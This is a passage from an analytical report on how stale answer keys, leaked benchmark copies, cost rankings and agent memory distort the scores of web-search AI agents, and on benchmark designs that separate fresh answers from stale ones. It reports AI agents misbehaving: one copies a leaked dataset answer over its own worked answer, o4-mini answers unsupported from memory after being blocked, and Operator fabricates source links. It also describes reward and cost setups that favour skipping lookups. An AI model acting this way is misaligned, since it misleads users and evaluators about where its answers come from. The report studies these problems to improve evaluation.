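| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
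| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
| Reference and knowledge | 48 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

The table omits the smaller and mixed groups. Kamiński and colleagues don't state how much time passed between the recording and the repeat, so the 33% can't be turned into a yearly rate. Nearly half the calls went to law servers, many of them from one publisher. Without those, the share of identical results would be just under 40%.

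A tool call's result can also drift while the correct answer stays the same. For example, a search tool may list the same articles in a new order. The 67% is therefore probably well above the share of gold answers that would have gone out of date.

In the same study, human reviewers judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. A new answer key can therefore contain more errors than several years of drift would add, which is one reason Kamiński and colleagues don't grade final answers.

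#### When the question goes out of date

In WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, the questions themselves often go out of date. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 75 tasks with fixed dates. One is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which booking sites can no longer offer.

Developers have dealt with outdated dates in the tasks in different ways. Agent-E's developers added eight months to the dates, while many others don't say what they did. The choice affects how hard the task is, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

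Others removed tasks. According to Akkil and colleagues, Browser Use dropped 55 as impossible, although many were merely difficult. Skyvern dropped eight and made others easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original required five. Convergence dropped three. Google and OpenAI also removed tasks, but the number is unknown.

Decisions about which tasks to drop can change the order of the agents. Browser Use reported 89%, Skyvern 85.8% and Convergence 82%. If every dropped task counted as a failure, the scores would be about 81.4%, 84.7% and 81.6%, and Browser Use would fall from first to last. Counting them all as failures is too harsh, since some of the tasks were impossible, but it shows that a lead of a few points could come from the choice of tasks.

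Akkil and most of his coauthors work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, so they have an interest in the matter. Their revised benchmark sets its dates relative to the day of the test. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for the original. Age can't explain the whole difference, because the revision also replaced easy tasks and tightened the rules.

Researchers still use WebVoyager. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) note in *Back to Basics* that live-web benchmarks give up stability and reproducibility, and they report a 20-point gain on WebVoyager for their agent. A gain between two versions of an agent is safer to interpret than a comparison between papers, provided both versions attempted the same tasks at about the same time.

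### A worked example with 100 questions

None of these studies shows how an old key affects the score gap between an agent that searches and one that doesn't, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the size. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 30 of which have answers that can change. Each of those answers has a 10% chance of changing in any year and never returns to an earlier value. One agent looks up every question and always finds the current answer. The other never searches but perfectly recalls whatever was true at its memory date.

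After t years, the expected number of outdated gold answers is 30 × (1 − 0.9^t). That is 3.0 after one year, 5.7 after two, 8.1 after three and 12.3 after five. The expected scores after three years are as follows:

| Agent | True score | Score against the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Looks everything up | 100 | 91.9 |
| Recalls, with memory from the answer date | 91.9 | 100 |
| Recalls, with memory one year old | 97.0 | 94.3 |

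If the recalling agent's memory dates from the same time as the key, it scores 8.1 points higher than the searching agent when it should score 8.1 points lower. The benchmark misstates the difference between them by 16.3 points (twice 8.13) because each outdated gold answer causes the searching agent's correct answer to be marked wrong and the recalling agent's outdated answer to be marked right.

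The error is smaller when the recalling agent's memory is more recent. If its memory is one year old, it misses only the last year's changes, so it is actually 3.0 points worse than the agent that looks everything up. It also loses points when graded with the frozen key, because it has learned some changes that the key lacks. It still scores 2.4 points higher than the other agent, so the error in the gap between them is 5.4 points.

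More generally, let q be the chance that a fact stays unchanged for a year, and let s be the number of years from the answer date to the memory date. The error is 30 × (1 + q^s) × (1 − q^(t−s)). The last factor falls to zero as the memory date approaches the test date, because two agents with the same current answers get the same score.

The benchmark can also start out correct and become misleading. Suppose the model's memory is a year older than the key. On the day the key is written, the searching agent leads by 3.0 points, as it should. Over the next year, the key loses as much accuracy as the memory had already lost, and the two agents tie, although the searching agent is actually 5.7 points better by then. After three years, the agent that never searches scores 5.1 points higher.

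#### Faster and slower change

The result depends heavily on the rate of change. These are the figures after three years, again with 30 changeable questions:

| Yearly chance of change | Outdated gold answers | Error with memory from the answer date | Error with memory one year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 14.6 | 29.3 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 52.5 | 18.8 |

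A rate of 10% a year is plausible for ordinary factual questions. TriviaQA's drift score corresponds to about 6% a year since its release and TruthfulQA's to about 13%, although wrong web answers affect both estimates. Website tasks may change faster. At 10% a year, the imaginary benchmark would take more than five years to accumulate 13 outdated answers. Han found that many, including differing definitions, in a benchmark published the same year.

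The assumption of 30 changeable questions is high for some benchmarks and low for others. In the five question sets above, between 2% and 20% of questions were time-sensitive. Two of the 27 easy GAIA questions discussed earlier could still change. At that rate, about seven in 100, the error after three years would be 3.8 points instead of 16.3. In FreshQA, where half of the original questions have changing answers, the error would be about 27 points if nobody revised the key.

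Facts also change at different rates. Suppose half of the 30 questions have a 19% yearly chance of change and the other half 1%, so the average is still 10%. After three years, 7.5 answers are outdated, close to the 8.1 in the simple version. After ten years, 14.6 are outdated instead of 19.5, because most of the unstable facts have already changed. This could partly explain why older question sets aren't always more outdated.

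The two agents are extremes, since real agents look up some answers, recall others, and fail many questions for unrelated reasons. If the two agents could solve only 60% of the questions, regardless of type, all these differences would shrink by 40%. Facts that return to an earlier value and searches that turn up old pages would reduce them further. The 16.3 points are therefore closer to a worst case for these rates than to a typical error.

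### Newer models and leaked answers

As a benchmark ages, more of its answers also end up in the training data of newer models, as the closed-book scores on BrowseComp and GAIA suggest. This raises scores and makes them a worse measure of searching, but unlike drift, it doesn't make the answer key wrong.

Some tasks are a weak test of browsing from the start. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks ask for facts that are well known or that a simple search would find, such as the release date of a "Guardians of the Galaxy" film.

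Agents can also find leaked answers online during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on HLE, SimpleQA's short factual questions, and GPQA's graduate-level science questions. They checked whether each agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets.

This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions (80 to 86, depending on the agent), around 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's. The team ran these tests in May and June 2025, so the leakage occurred within months of HLE's release.

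To test whether the copies affected accuracy, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the overall HLE score would change by only about half a point, because so few questions were affected. The effect may be larger, because the team could detect only copies with recognisable web addresses on one site. However, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

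The team also limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, while GPQA scores barely changed. The drops could mean that later pages leak answers, but the limit also removes later pages that are informative without leaking answers. It also relies on publication dates, which some pages lack.

Leakage and drift can combine. If an agent found a copy of SelfAware online and submitted its gold answer for the most populous country, "China", it would get the point for an outdated answer, even though the agent's trace would show a search and an opened page.

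Researchers can separate drift from the other two effects by grading an agent's saved answers twice, once with the old key and once with an updated one. The model's training and the pages it found are the same both times, so any difference in the score comes from the key. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison on one date for models that couldn't search. For search agents, FreshQA's dated versions could supply the keys. Running the same agents every few months and grading each run against both the first version and the current one would show how the error grows, without assuming a rate of change.

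## Do cost rankings and agent memory reward reusing old answers?

The worked example with 100 questions counted marks but left out cost. Lookups cost money because the developer pays for the text the model reads, and some leaderboards now show cost beside accuracy. An agent that skips a lookup costs less to run, whether or not its answer is still true.

### Ranking agents by accuracy and cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They plotted each agent's accuracy against its cost and marked the Pareto frontier, the best accuracy available at each budget. A developer could randomly send 30% of tasks to one agent and the rest to another, so the frontier excludes any agent that falls below the straight line between two others.

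*GAIA Benchmark*, an older copy of the leaderboard's page for GAIA's public questions, lists Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% for $665.89 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64.2% for $122.49. Both were on the frontier. With 165 questions, those scores mean 107 and 106 right answers, so Opus 4 cost $543 more for one more right answer. The page lists a single run for each, and a repeat could easily reverse their order.

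The two runs used the same scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) but different models, so the gap in cost doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped any lookups. Prices per token differed by up to two orders of magnitude among the models Kapoor and colleagues tested, and an agent with a cheap model can search a lot for little money.

Comparing runs of one model removes that problem. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* reports that the model scored 74.5% for $178.20 with the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold and 30.9% for $451.84 with Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. *HF Open Deep Research* lists fifteen GAIA runs with the second scaffold, none on the frontier. So a higher bill can come with a much lower score, but these figures don't show how many searches either agent made.

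A Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that cost $178.20 now leads the GAIA ranking on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with higher accuracy and lower cost than the Claude Opus 4 run. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet run, which cost $122.49, now falls below the cost-accuracy frontier. The o4-mini run scored 58.2% for $73.26, so sending 47% of the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rest to o4-mini would match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost and get about 65.9% right.

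The Princeton team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the ranking is about a year old. The team's reliability ratings cover consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. None measures whether an agent looked an answer up, and an agent that always recalls the same answer would presumably score well on consistency.

### Unsupported answers in the traces

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' traces on four benchmarks. GAIA was not among them, but AssistantBench, a fairly similar set of web research tasks, was. Its prompt includes an instruction not to guess. The team flagged answers that agents gave without the necessary retrieval, such as a claim that a bar had wheelchair access when the agent hadn't checked any source.

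The flag applied to 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Human reviewers checked 49 flagged runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. Many answers that scored on AssistantBench therefore lacked some of the evidence the task required. In one run, a review site blocked o4-mini, which then answered from "external knowledge" without retrieving anything. Other agents extrapolated from partial data, such as by treating snowfall figures for some years as if they covered the whole decade.

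The traces also contain evidence that checking helps. Agents that confirmed a result with a second source succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 55% for those that didn't. The gap could partly reflect easier tasks, where a second source is easier to find. The team didn't test whether any of the unsupported answers were out of date.

### When does a lookup pay?

Let L be the chance that the scorer marks an answer right if the agent looks it up, and R the chance if it doesn't. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training models to use visual tools, shows that when a correct final answer is the only reward, the expected gain from calling a tool is L − R. Suppose a lookup costs c and the developer would pay w for one more right answer. The lookup then pays only if

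L − R > c / w.

When the model can reliably recall the answer to a question, L and R are equal, so skipping the lookup cuts the cost without changing accuracy. This improves the leaderboard position whatever the value of w. If an agent could recall 60 of GAIA's 165 public answers and each lookup cost 50 cents, skipping those 60 lookups would save $30.

When a lookup helps only a little, whether it is worth making depends on w. On the older GAIA frontier, moving from o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added ten right answers for an extra $49.23, or about $4.92 each. At that price, a ten-cent lookup has to raise the chance of a mark by at least two percentage points to justify its cost.

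Outdated gold answers lower the measured gain. Suppose an agent finds the current answer 90% of the time when it searches, and can recall the answer that was true on the answer date 80% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of the facts change after that date.

| Situation | With lookup | From memory | Gain from lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts have changed | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 10% have changed, true accuracy | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
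| 10% have changed, scored with the old key | 81% | 80% | 1 point |

The changes make lookups more useful to a user, but the measured gain falls to one point, below the two-point threshold. A developer who relied on the score would remove the lookup. In general, suppose a search finds the current answer with probability a, the model recalls the old one with probability r, and a share d of the facts has changed. The old key then understates the gain by d(a + r).

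Having 10% of gold answers outdated is high for a whole benchmark. At 2%, the measured gain from lookups would still be 8.2 points, enough to justify their cost. The danger is greater if the agent learns to search for some kinds of question and rely on memory for others. About a third of the gold answers to time-sensitive questions in older question sets are outdated. Under the same assumptions, lookups would score 60% on those questions and memory 80%, so searching would lower the agent's score even if it were free.

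All this assumes a memory as old as the key. If the memory is newer or older, the incentive to skip lookups is weaker.

### Training on final answers and tool calls

Training can create the same incentive. The visual-tool model was trained by having it make several attempts at each question and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt is correct, they all score the same, so training favors neither the attempts that used a tool nor those that didn't. But if each tool call lowers the score even slightly, the attempts without tool calls score above average, and training reinforces them.

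Some penalties discourage redundant tool calls without teaching the model to answer from memory. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for small language models that shrinks when a model makes more tool calls than expected. The model earns the reward by making the expected calls with the right arguments, so it also loses credit if it skips one. The risk of teaching a model to answer from memory arises when a reward penalizes every call and otherwise depends only on the final answer, especially if the training questions have outdated gold answers.

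Reinforcement learning can also increase tool use. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and working tool calls rose from an average of below one per attempt to about one, while accuracy improved. That fits the break-even condition, since the calls helped. But the solution to a number puzzle never goes out of date, so the experiment couldn't have produced a stale answer.

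### Agents that store earlier results

An agent can also save money by keeping what it learned on earlier tasks. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a "case bank". Each case records a task, the agent's plan for it and whether the plan succeeded. On a new task, the agent retrieves similar cases and gives them to the model that writes the plan.

The team started with an empty bank and ran the agent over GAIA's public questions three times, storing both successes and failures. The agent solved 87.9% of the questions in at least one of three attempts. With the bank from those runs, it scored 79.4% on the hidden test questions.

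Stored cases account for only a small part of such gains. On seven older question sets, five passes raised the agent's score from 80.5% to 85.4% with the better of two memory designs, and from 78.7% to 84.5% without the case bank. The rest of the improvement may come from counting the best of several attempts.

A stored plan should also stay useful longer than a stored answer. If the plan is to open the trial registry and read the enrolment field, following it again returns the current number. The success label is less reliable, because when an old key marks an agent wrong for correctly reporting a changed fact, the bank records a good plan as a failure. One version of Memento trains a small network on these labels to choose which cases to retrieve, so it could learn to prefer plans that reproduce the key. The experiments don't test this. The paper's opening question is how agents can keep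 learning from a changing environment, but its four benchmarks keep the same gold answers from one pass to the next.

#### Memory systems from 2026

*AutoMem* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates the design of an agent's memory. Its program combines options for what to store and how to store it, retrieve it and clean it up, then scores each combination by how many answers match the key. The team prefers the cheaper of two designs with similar accuracy. On GAIA and two other web research benchmarks, the resulting designs beat the best human-designed ones by 2.8 points on average. With one of the two models tested, they also used 14.3% fewer tokens than the most accurate alternatives.

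Du and colleagues name stale entries as one cause of failure, and their clean-up options include forgetting and resolving conflicts. But when the answer key is frozen, deleting an expired answer can't earn a point, so the scores give the search little basis for selecting a design that does it. Forgetting doesn't necessarily lose points either, since the best human-designed memory on GAIA was MemoryBank, which lets old, rarely useful entries fade and reinforces the ones that matter to the user. That rule could still preserve a stale answer if people ask for it often.

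In *MemScope* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a second agent repairs the code of the main agent's memory. The system records accuracy, time and cost as the main agent works, and starts a repair when accuracy falls more than five percentage points below its earlier best on the same tasks. With DeepSeek V3.2, it scored 83.6% on GAIA's public questions, compared with 60.6% for the underlying search agent alone. Some of that gain may come from earlier exposure to the questions, because the team developed the memory on 30 tasks that presumably belong to the same public set. On 70 other tasks from the xBench benchmark, the agent answered 55 correctly with the repaired memory and 49 with the original.

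If facts changed, the repair rule would favor stale answers over current ones. An agent that repeated its stored answers would keep matching the old key, so no repair would start, while an agent that replaced them with current ones would lose accuracy and could trigger a repair. Su and colleagues sensibly forbid the repair agent to write answers into the code, but the stored experience is separate from the code and survives each repair.

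Neither GAIA nor xBench changes its gold answers between passes, so these scores can't measure whether either system would discard an expired fact. A cost ranking could add to the problem. Princeton's leaderboard counts the cost of an agent's run on the test questions, which would presumably leave out what the agent spent earlier to fill its memory.

### When skipping a search is right

Searching can lower accuracy as well as cost money. Zhou and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini with live search and other tools, before adding a planner or a case bank. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

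| Question set | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 21.5% | 84.8% | +63.3 |
| HLE | 8.7% | 15.8% | +7.1 |
| HotpotQA | 67.2% | 67.8% | +0.6 |
| PopQA | 53.5% | 50.2% | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA | 89.1% | 80.7% | −8.4 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1% | 55.3% | −14.8 |

Almost any affordable lookup would be worth its price on SimpleQA, but on Natural Questions a developer would do better to switch the tools off, even if they were free. The team attributes the losses on older sets to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the material in training. Outdated gold answers probably add to the losses, but they seem to affect too few Natural Questions items to explain a drop of nearly 15 points.

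Poor tool use also explains some of it. Adding a planner raised the average on the seven older sets from 60.7% to 72.2%, above the 62.8% that o4-mini scored without tools. On Natural Questions, though, the agent with a planner scored 67.8%, still below the model without tools.

Each search also gives the model more to read. On a sample of GAIA's hardest questions, Memento read about 121,000 tokens per task and wrote fewer than 10,000. That reading is wasted when the question asks for a settled fact the model already knows. For a user, the break-even condition still applies, but it uses the chance that the answer is true instead of the chance that it matches the key.

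Cost rankings also don't always favor the agent that does less. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher token use was associated with higher accuracy on six of their nine benchmarks, although the most expensive model reached the frontier on only one benchmark.

None of these studies shows that cost rankings cause stale answers in deployment. They measure agents on benchmarks, and none counts the outdated answers users received after a developer removed lookups to improve a ranking. The incentive to remove lookups follows from the arithmetic of cost rankings, but its effect on the agents people use remains a conjecture.

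## What would make a benchmark tell fresh answers from stale ones?

Agents that skip lookups can do well on a frozen benchmark because the score doesn't depend on the lookup. To tell fresh answers from stale ones, a benchmark would need to check whether an answer is true on the test date and whether the agent took it from a source it consulted during the run. Researchers have tried several designs, described below, but most establish only one of the two.

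### Report a closed-book score beside the main score

The cheapest change is to publish a closed-book score with every result. The extra run costs little because the model reads no pages.

A reader can learn little from the two totals alone about where an agent's points came from, as the BrowseComp results for MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.6 showed. With results for each question, a reader can work out how the agent did on the questions the model couldn't answer unaided, where a right answer usually came from a search.

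The closed-book run also gives an estimate of v(M), the answer the model remembers. If a model answers "China" to the population question without tools and "India" with them, its search has probably replaced a stale answer. If it answers "China" both times, either it didn't search or the search didn't help. This comparison only works on questions where the remembered answer is out of date, and a frozen key can't identify those questions.

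### Renew the questions or the answers

RealTimeQA, a 2023 benchmark by Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, adds new questions on a schedule. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 2,340 time-sensitive questions, that people curate it by hand, and that nobody rechecks the old questions when new ones appear. The last claim may be too harsh, because the same comparison lists FreshQA as unmaintained even though its team kept revising the answers.

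New questions make it hard for a model to rely on memory, but the people who write them may filter out changing facts, as LiveBrowseComp and LiveNewsBench show. Revising the answers to existing questions, as FreshQA does, keeps those facts in the test. If somebody revises every gold answer on the day of the test, the answer date equals the test date, and only cases 1 and 2 of the five can occur. That removes the reversed scores, but questions about settled facts still don't show whether the agent searched.

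Automation has made it cheap to renew a benchmark. *YourBench* (2025) describes software that has several language models write questions from a set of documents, then discards questions whose supporting quotations don't match the text. The software recreated seven subject tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, for under $15 in total.

In a separate test on documents published after 1 March 2025, annotators checked 2,000 generated questions and found about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The invalid share, about 15%, is higher than the share of outdated answers in any of the five older question sets that Jiang and colleagues checked. Renewing a benchmark with generated questions could therefore add more errors than it removes if no human reviews them.

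### Keep the old answers and their dates

A revised key marks both "China" and "Brazil" wrong on the population question. The key has to keep the former values to count outdated answers separately.

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) checks answers against Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts were true. At the time of the test, it retrieves the current value of a fact and the earlier ones, with their dates. If the question is which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, "Al-Nassr" counts as correct and "Juventus" as outdated, because he played there from 2018 to 2021. A club he never played for counts as irrelevant.

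An outdated answer also helps date the model's knowledge. A model that answers "Juventus" probably learned the fact from text written between 2018 and 2021, and many such answers together can be used to estimate its memory date.

According to a summary of the paper, GPT-4 answered 80% of the time-sensitive questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 76% correctly. GPT-2, from 2019, gave outdated answers to 42%, and the small model OpenELM-1.1B gave them to 47%. However, the method depends on Wikidata being current and suits facts with a simple structure better than BrowseComp's long chains of clues.

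#### Outdated pages in the search results

Ouyang and colleagues built a much larger set, HOH, with 96,124 questions. Software compares monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts have changed. For example, the basketball player Russell Westbrook's page listed his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in July 2024 and the Denver Nuggets in August. A language model then writes a question with the old and new answers, and HOH stores each answer with its supporting sentence and date. If the fact changes again, the software adds another answer.

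HOH also includes a search engine that holds old and new versions of the articles. To measure the effect of an outdated passage, Ouyang and colleagues gave three models a passage with the current answer and an irrelevant passage, then added a passage with the old answer. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

| Model | Right, without old passage | Wrong, without old passage | Right, with old passage | Wrong, with old passage |
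|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 4.1% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 4.6% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 3.5% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model didn't commit to an answer. The order of the passages also affected accuracy. When given only the current and the old passage, Qwen answered 42% of questions correctly if the current one came first and 70% if it came last. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the current passage first, at 90% compared with 75%.

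These models are small by current standards and couldn't search further, so a modern agent may handle old pages better. If an agent answers "Clippers", a grader using a key with validity periods can identify that as a former answer, but can't tell whether the agent remembered it or read it on an old page.

HOH's main results don't fully use the stored answers either. A language model labels each response as perfect, missing or harmful, and "harmful" covers every kind of wrong answer. Most of the additional wrong answers are presumably the outdated values, but the main results don't count them separately.

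### Judge the answer against its sources

A benchmark can also do without a stored answer for most of its tasks. For *Mind2Web 2*, Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 130 tasks for search agents, many with answers that change. One task is to choose five pieces of furniture within a budget. A shop's prices and stock vary, so nobody can fix the right answer in advance, but the team knows what a good answer has to satisfy. They wrote these criteria into a rubric for each task, arranged as a tree.

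A program uses OpenAI's o4-mini to extract the claims and links from an agent's answer, then checks the claims against saved copies of the linked pages. One task asks for five pieces of furniture, including a wardrobe, within a budget. If the wardrobe fails any of its criteria, it gets no credit, but the other four pieces can still get partial credit. If the total exceeds the budget, the whole answer fails.

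This method catches stale answers that a frozen key could reward. An agent that remembers last year's price and links to the shop's page will fail, because the page now shows a different price. An agent that invents its sources should also fail. In one answer, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator made up three links that resembled Federal Reserve and Reuters pages.

Gou and colleagues identified 57 tasks that explicitly vary with time. Most of the ten systems they tested did worse on these than on the other tasks, which they attribute to limited access to live websites. Operator and the human participants could use live sites freely, and they did about as well on the time-varying tasks as on the others, or better. The time-varying tasks may differ from the rest in other ways, but the human results suggest that they aren't simply harder.

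#### How a stale answer could still pass

The program assumes that the cited pages are truthful, and it needs only one page that supports a claim. For example, it accepted one agent's answer of 2016 even though one of the two pages the agent cited had 2016 and the other had 2017. An agent that answered "China" to the population question and cited a page from 2022 might therefore also pass, unless the rubric asked for a recent source.

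A fresh answer can also fail if a page changes before the program saves a copy. The copies are meant to show the pages as they were when the agent answered, but the team saves them after collecting the answers. According to *Mind2Web 2 Overview*, the project page from Ohio State University's NLP Group, developers send in their agents' answers and the organisers run the evaluation. Prices can change during any delay between those steps. The team reduced this risk by excluding answers that change constantly, such as exchange rates.

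Human checks support the program's accuracy, though perhaps less strongly than the reported 99% suggests. One evaluator repeated 720 of the program's judgements and disagreed with 35, a raw agreement of 95%. A developer of the grading programs then reviewed those 35 and, in discussion with the evaluator, attributed 27 to human error. Nobody rechecked the judgements on which the evaluator and the program agreed.

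Building the benchmark took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task. That is about four times as long as GAIA's annotators spent on each question, although these tasks are longer.

### Grade the trace

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark that checks the agent's steps as well as its final product. In each of its 110 tasks, an agent researches a topic on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Because a model may have memorised the information, some checks require a list of every page the agent visited. The scoring program downloads those pages and tests whether the information in the finished document could have come from them.

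These "web visit checks" make up 7% of the 2,716 scoring steps and appear in 68% of the tasks. An agent that filled in everything correctly from memory would lose little partial credit, but it would fail about two thirds of the tasks because full success requires every step to pass.

KNOWS doesn't generally require the source to be recent, because it is meant to cover information that doesn't change. To detect outdated answers, a trace check would have to confirm that the agent opened a page, that the page was current and that it supported the final answer. Many pages have no reliable date, so the scorer may have to save the page during the run and compare it with other sources.

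Some commercial agents also make trace grading difficult. Gill and colleagues got no browsing trace from Perplexity's Comet, their best-performing agent, and had to check its web visits by hand. The scoring programs also make mistakes, and an expert agreed with 82 of 100 sampled judgements.

The population question shows how the designs differ. The last column is for a scorer that checks for a current source as well as a correct answer.

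| What the agent does | Frozen key | Revised key | Key with validity periods | Validity periods and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up "India" | Wrong | Right | Right | Right, with a current source |
| Recalls "India" | Wrong | Right | Right | Right, but without a source |
| Recalls "China" | Right | Wrong | Outdated | Outdated, without a source |
| Copies "China" from an old page | Right | Wrong | Outdated | Outdated, from an old source |

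An agent can still search without using what it finds. Suppose it has already decided on "India", opens a current page, ignores the contents and submits its original answer. Its trace looks the same as that of an agent that learned the answer from the page. The answer is correct this time, but the trace can't show whether the agent would have changed its answer if the page had contradicted it.

### Change the page and ask again

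A tester can tell whether an answer is fresh or stale by changing the fact in a saved copy of the website. GAIA's question about the acne trial, with its gold answer of 90, is a convenient example.

First, the tester asks for the enrolment without tools and confirms that the model answers 90 from memory. The agent then answers with access to a saved copy of the registry page, which also shows 90. For the second run, the tester changes the enrolment in the saved copy to 94 and asks again. Each answer is right if it matches the saved copy in that run.

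| First answer (page shows 90) | Second answer (page shows 94) | What the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 94 | The answer followed the page, so the lookup overrode the model's memory |
| 90 | 90 | The agent reused a remembered or stored answer, or read 94 and rejected it |
| Anything else | 94 | The agent can use the page but doesn't do so reliably |
| Anything else | Anything else | Neither lookup succeeded; a second answer of 90 points to memory |

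The agents in the top two rows both get the point on the original page but give different answers on the changed one. The tester can then check the trace to see whether the agent that repeated 90 ever opened the page. If that agent keeps results from earlier runs, the tester can erase them and repeat the second run. An answer of 94 would then suggest that the 90 came from the stored results.

One pair of runs is weak evidence, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent reads the page in 80% of its attempts and otherwise answers 90, the original value, from memory. It scores 100% on the original page and 80% on the changed one. The 20-point drop measures how often it answered without using the page, which the original score doesn't show.

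The edit takes seconds, but making the other saved pages consistent with it can take much longer. If another page still lists 90 participants, an agent could reasonably rely on that page. The new value also has to be plausible, or a careful agent may be right to treat it as a likely error. BrowseComp-Plus would be a good place to start because people have already labeled the documents that support each answer.

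A tester could avoid inventing facts by using HOH's pairs of old and new articles, showing an agent only the July version of Westbrook's page, then only the August version. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this, but they put both versions in the same search engine, which tests whether a model can choose between them. *DeepStress*, which replaces the search results with false documents, and the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment that removed the supporting evidence also come close. In *TimeWarp*, the websites change between runs but the facts on them don't.

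Passing this test shows that an agent will accept a correction from a source it trusts. The agent may still struggle on the live web, where it has to choose among pages of different ages.

### The case for a fixed key

Updating a benchmark's questions or answers as the world changes makes scores harder to compare. If an agent scores 80% in January and 84% on an updated version in July, it isn't clear whether the agent improved. A disputed grade is also harder to recheck years later.

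On the live web, a frozen key solves only part of this problem, because the search engine and the pages also change between January and July. A snapshot solves the rest, but it can't test whether an agent's answers are current unless somebody updates or alters the snapshot.

Dated versions restore some of the comparability between scores. The software page for OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2* (2025) labels a set of scoring scripts 14 July 2025, so a developer can state which version produced a score. If the organisers also keep the pages they saved for scoring, a critic can check a disputed price against the saved copy, even after the shop has changed the live page.

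Publishing two scores, one with the original key and one with the current key, would help more. Suppose the answers to five of 100 questions have changed, and two agents each get 77 of the other 95 right. On the five changed questions, one agent gives the new answer to four and the other gives the old answer to four. The agent that gives old answers scores higher with the original key but lower with the current one.

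| Agent | Original key | Current key |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answers | 77 | 81 |
| Gives the old answers | 81 | 77 |

Reporting both scores keeps the results comparable with earlier ones and shows whether each agent gives more old answers or new ones. An agent that gives two old answers and two new ones could still get equal scores, so the developer should also publish the results for the changed questions.

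Replacing a benchmark's questions may change models' rankings less than their scores. When *YourBench* replaced the MMLU questions with new ones, all eight models scored lower but stayed in the same order. The test used exam questions rather than web searches, so the result may not apply to agents. Anyone who needs a single score to track for five years would still do best with a frozen set of settled facts, reported separately from a test of current facts.

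FreshQA shows that a small team can revise answers about once a week. DynamicMCPBench scores agents against recorded tool results, so nobody has to keep final answers up to date, but the score does not measure whether an answer is true today.

### Have the maintainers kept their promises?

Gou and colleagues promised to review the tasks in Mind2Web 2 periodically and to update or replace any that website changes had seriously affected. They have kept at least part of that promise. On 23 October 2025, four months after release, they switched several tasks from fixed dates to relative ones, according to the change log on the benchmark's Hugging Face page. A copy of the page from June 2026 lists no later updates.

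The October update also released the scoring scripts for all the test tasks. The plan described in the paper was to keep these hidden, partly so that developers couldn't train agents on them. Releasing them makes the scores easier to audit, but also makes that training possible. The risk is smaller for time-varying tasks than it would be with a frozen key, because knowing the criteria doesn't reveal today's price.

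Live tasks need upkeep. *Online-Mind2Web*, a related benchmark, updated 36 of its 300 tasks in 2025 because they were no longer valid or ran into CAPTCHAs. It added a date to each updated task's identifier to distinguish it from the old version.

Gill and colleagues based their policy for KNOWS on Mind2Web 2's and made it more specific. They promise to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals, log every change as a new version and archive the old ones. KNOWS came out only in 2026, and it is not yet clear whether the team is keeping to this schedule. Each task took 9 to 18 hours to build, so replacing 12% of all the tasks, the share that Online-Mind2Web had to update, would take roughly 120 to 240 hours.
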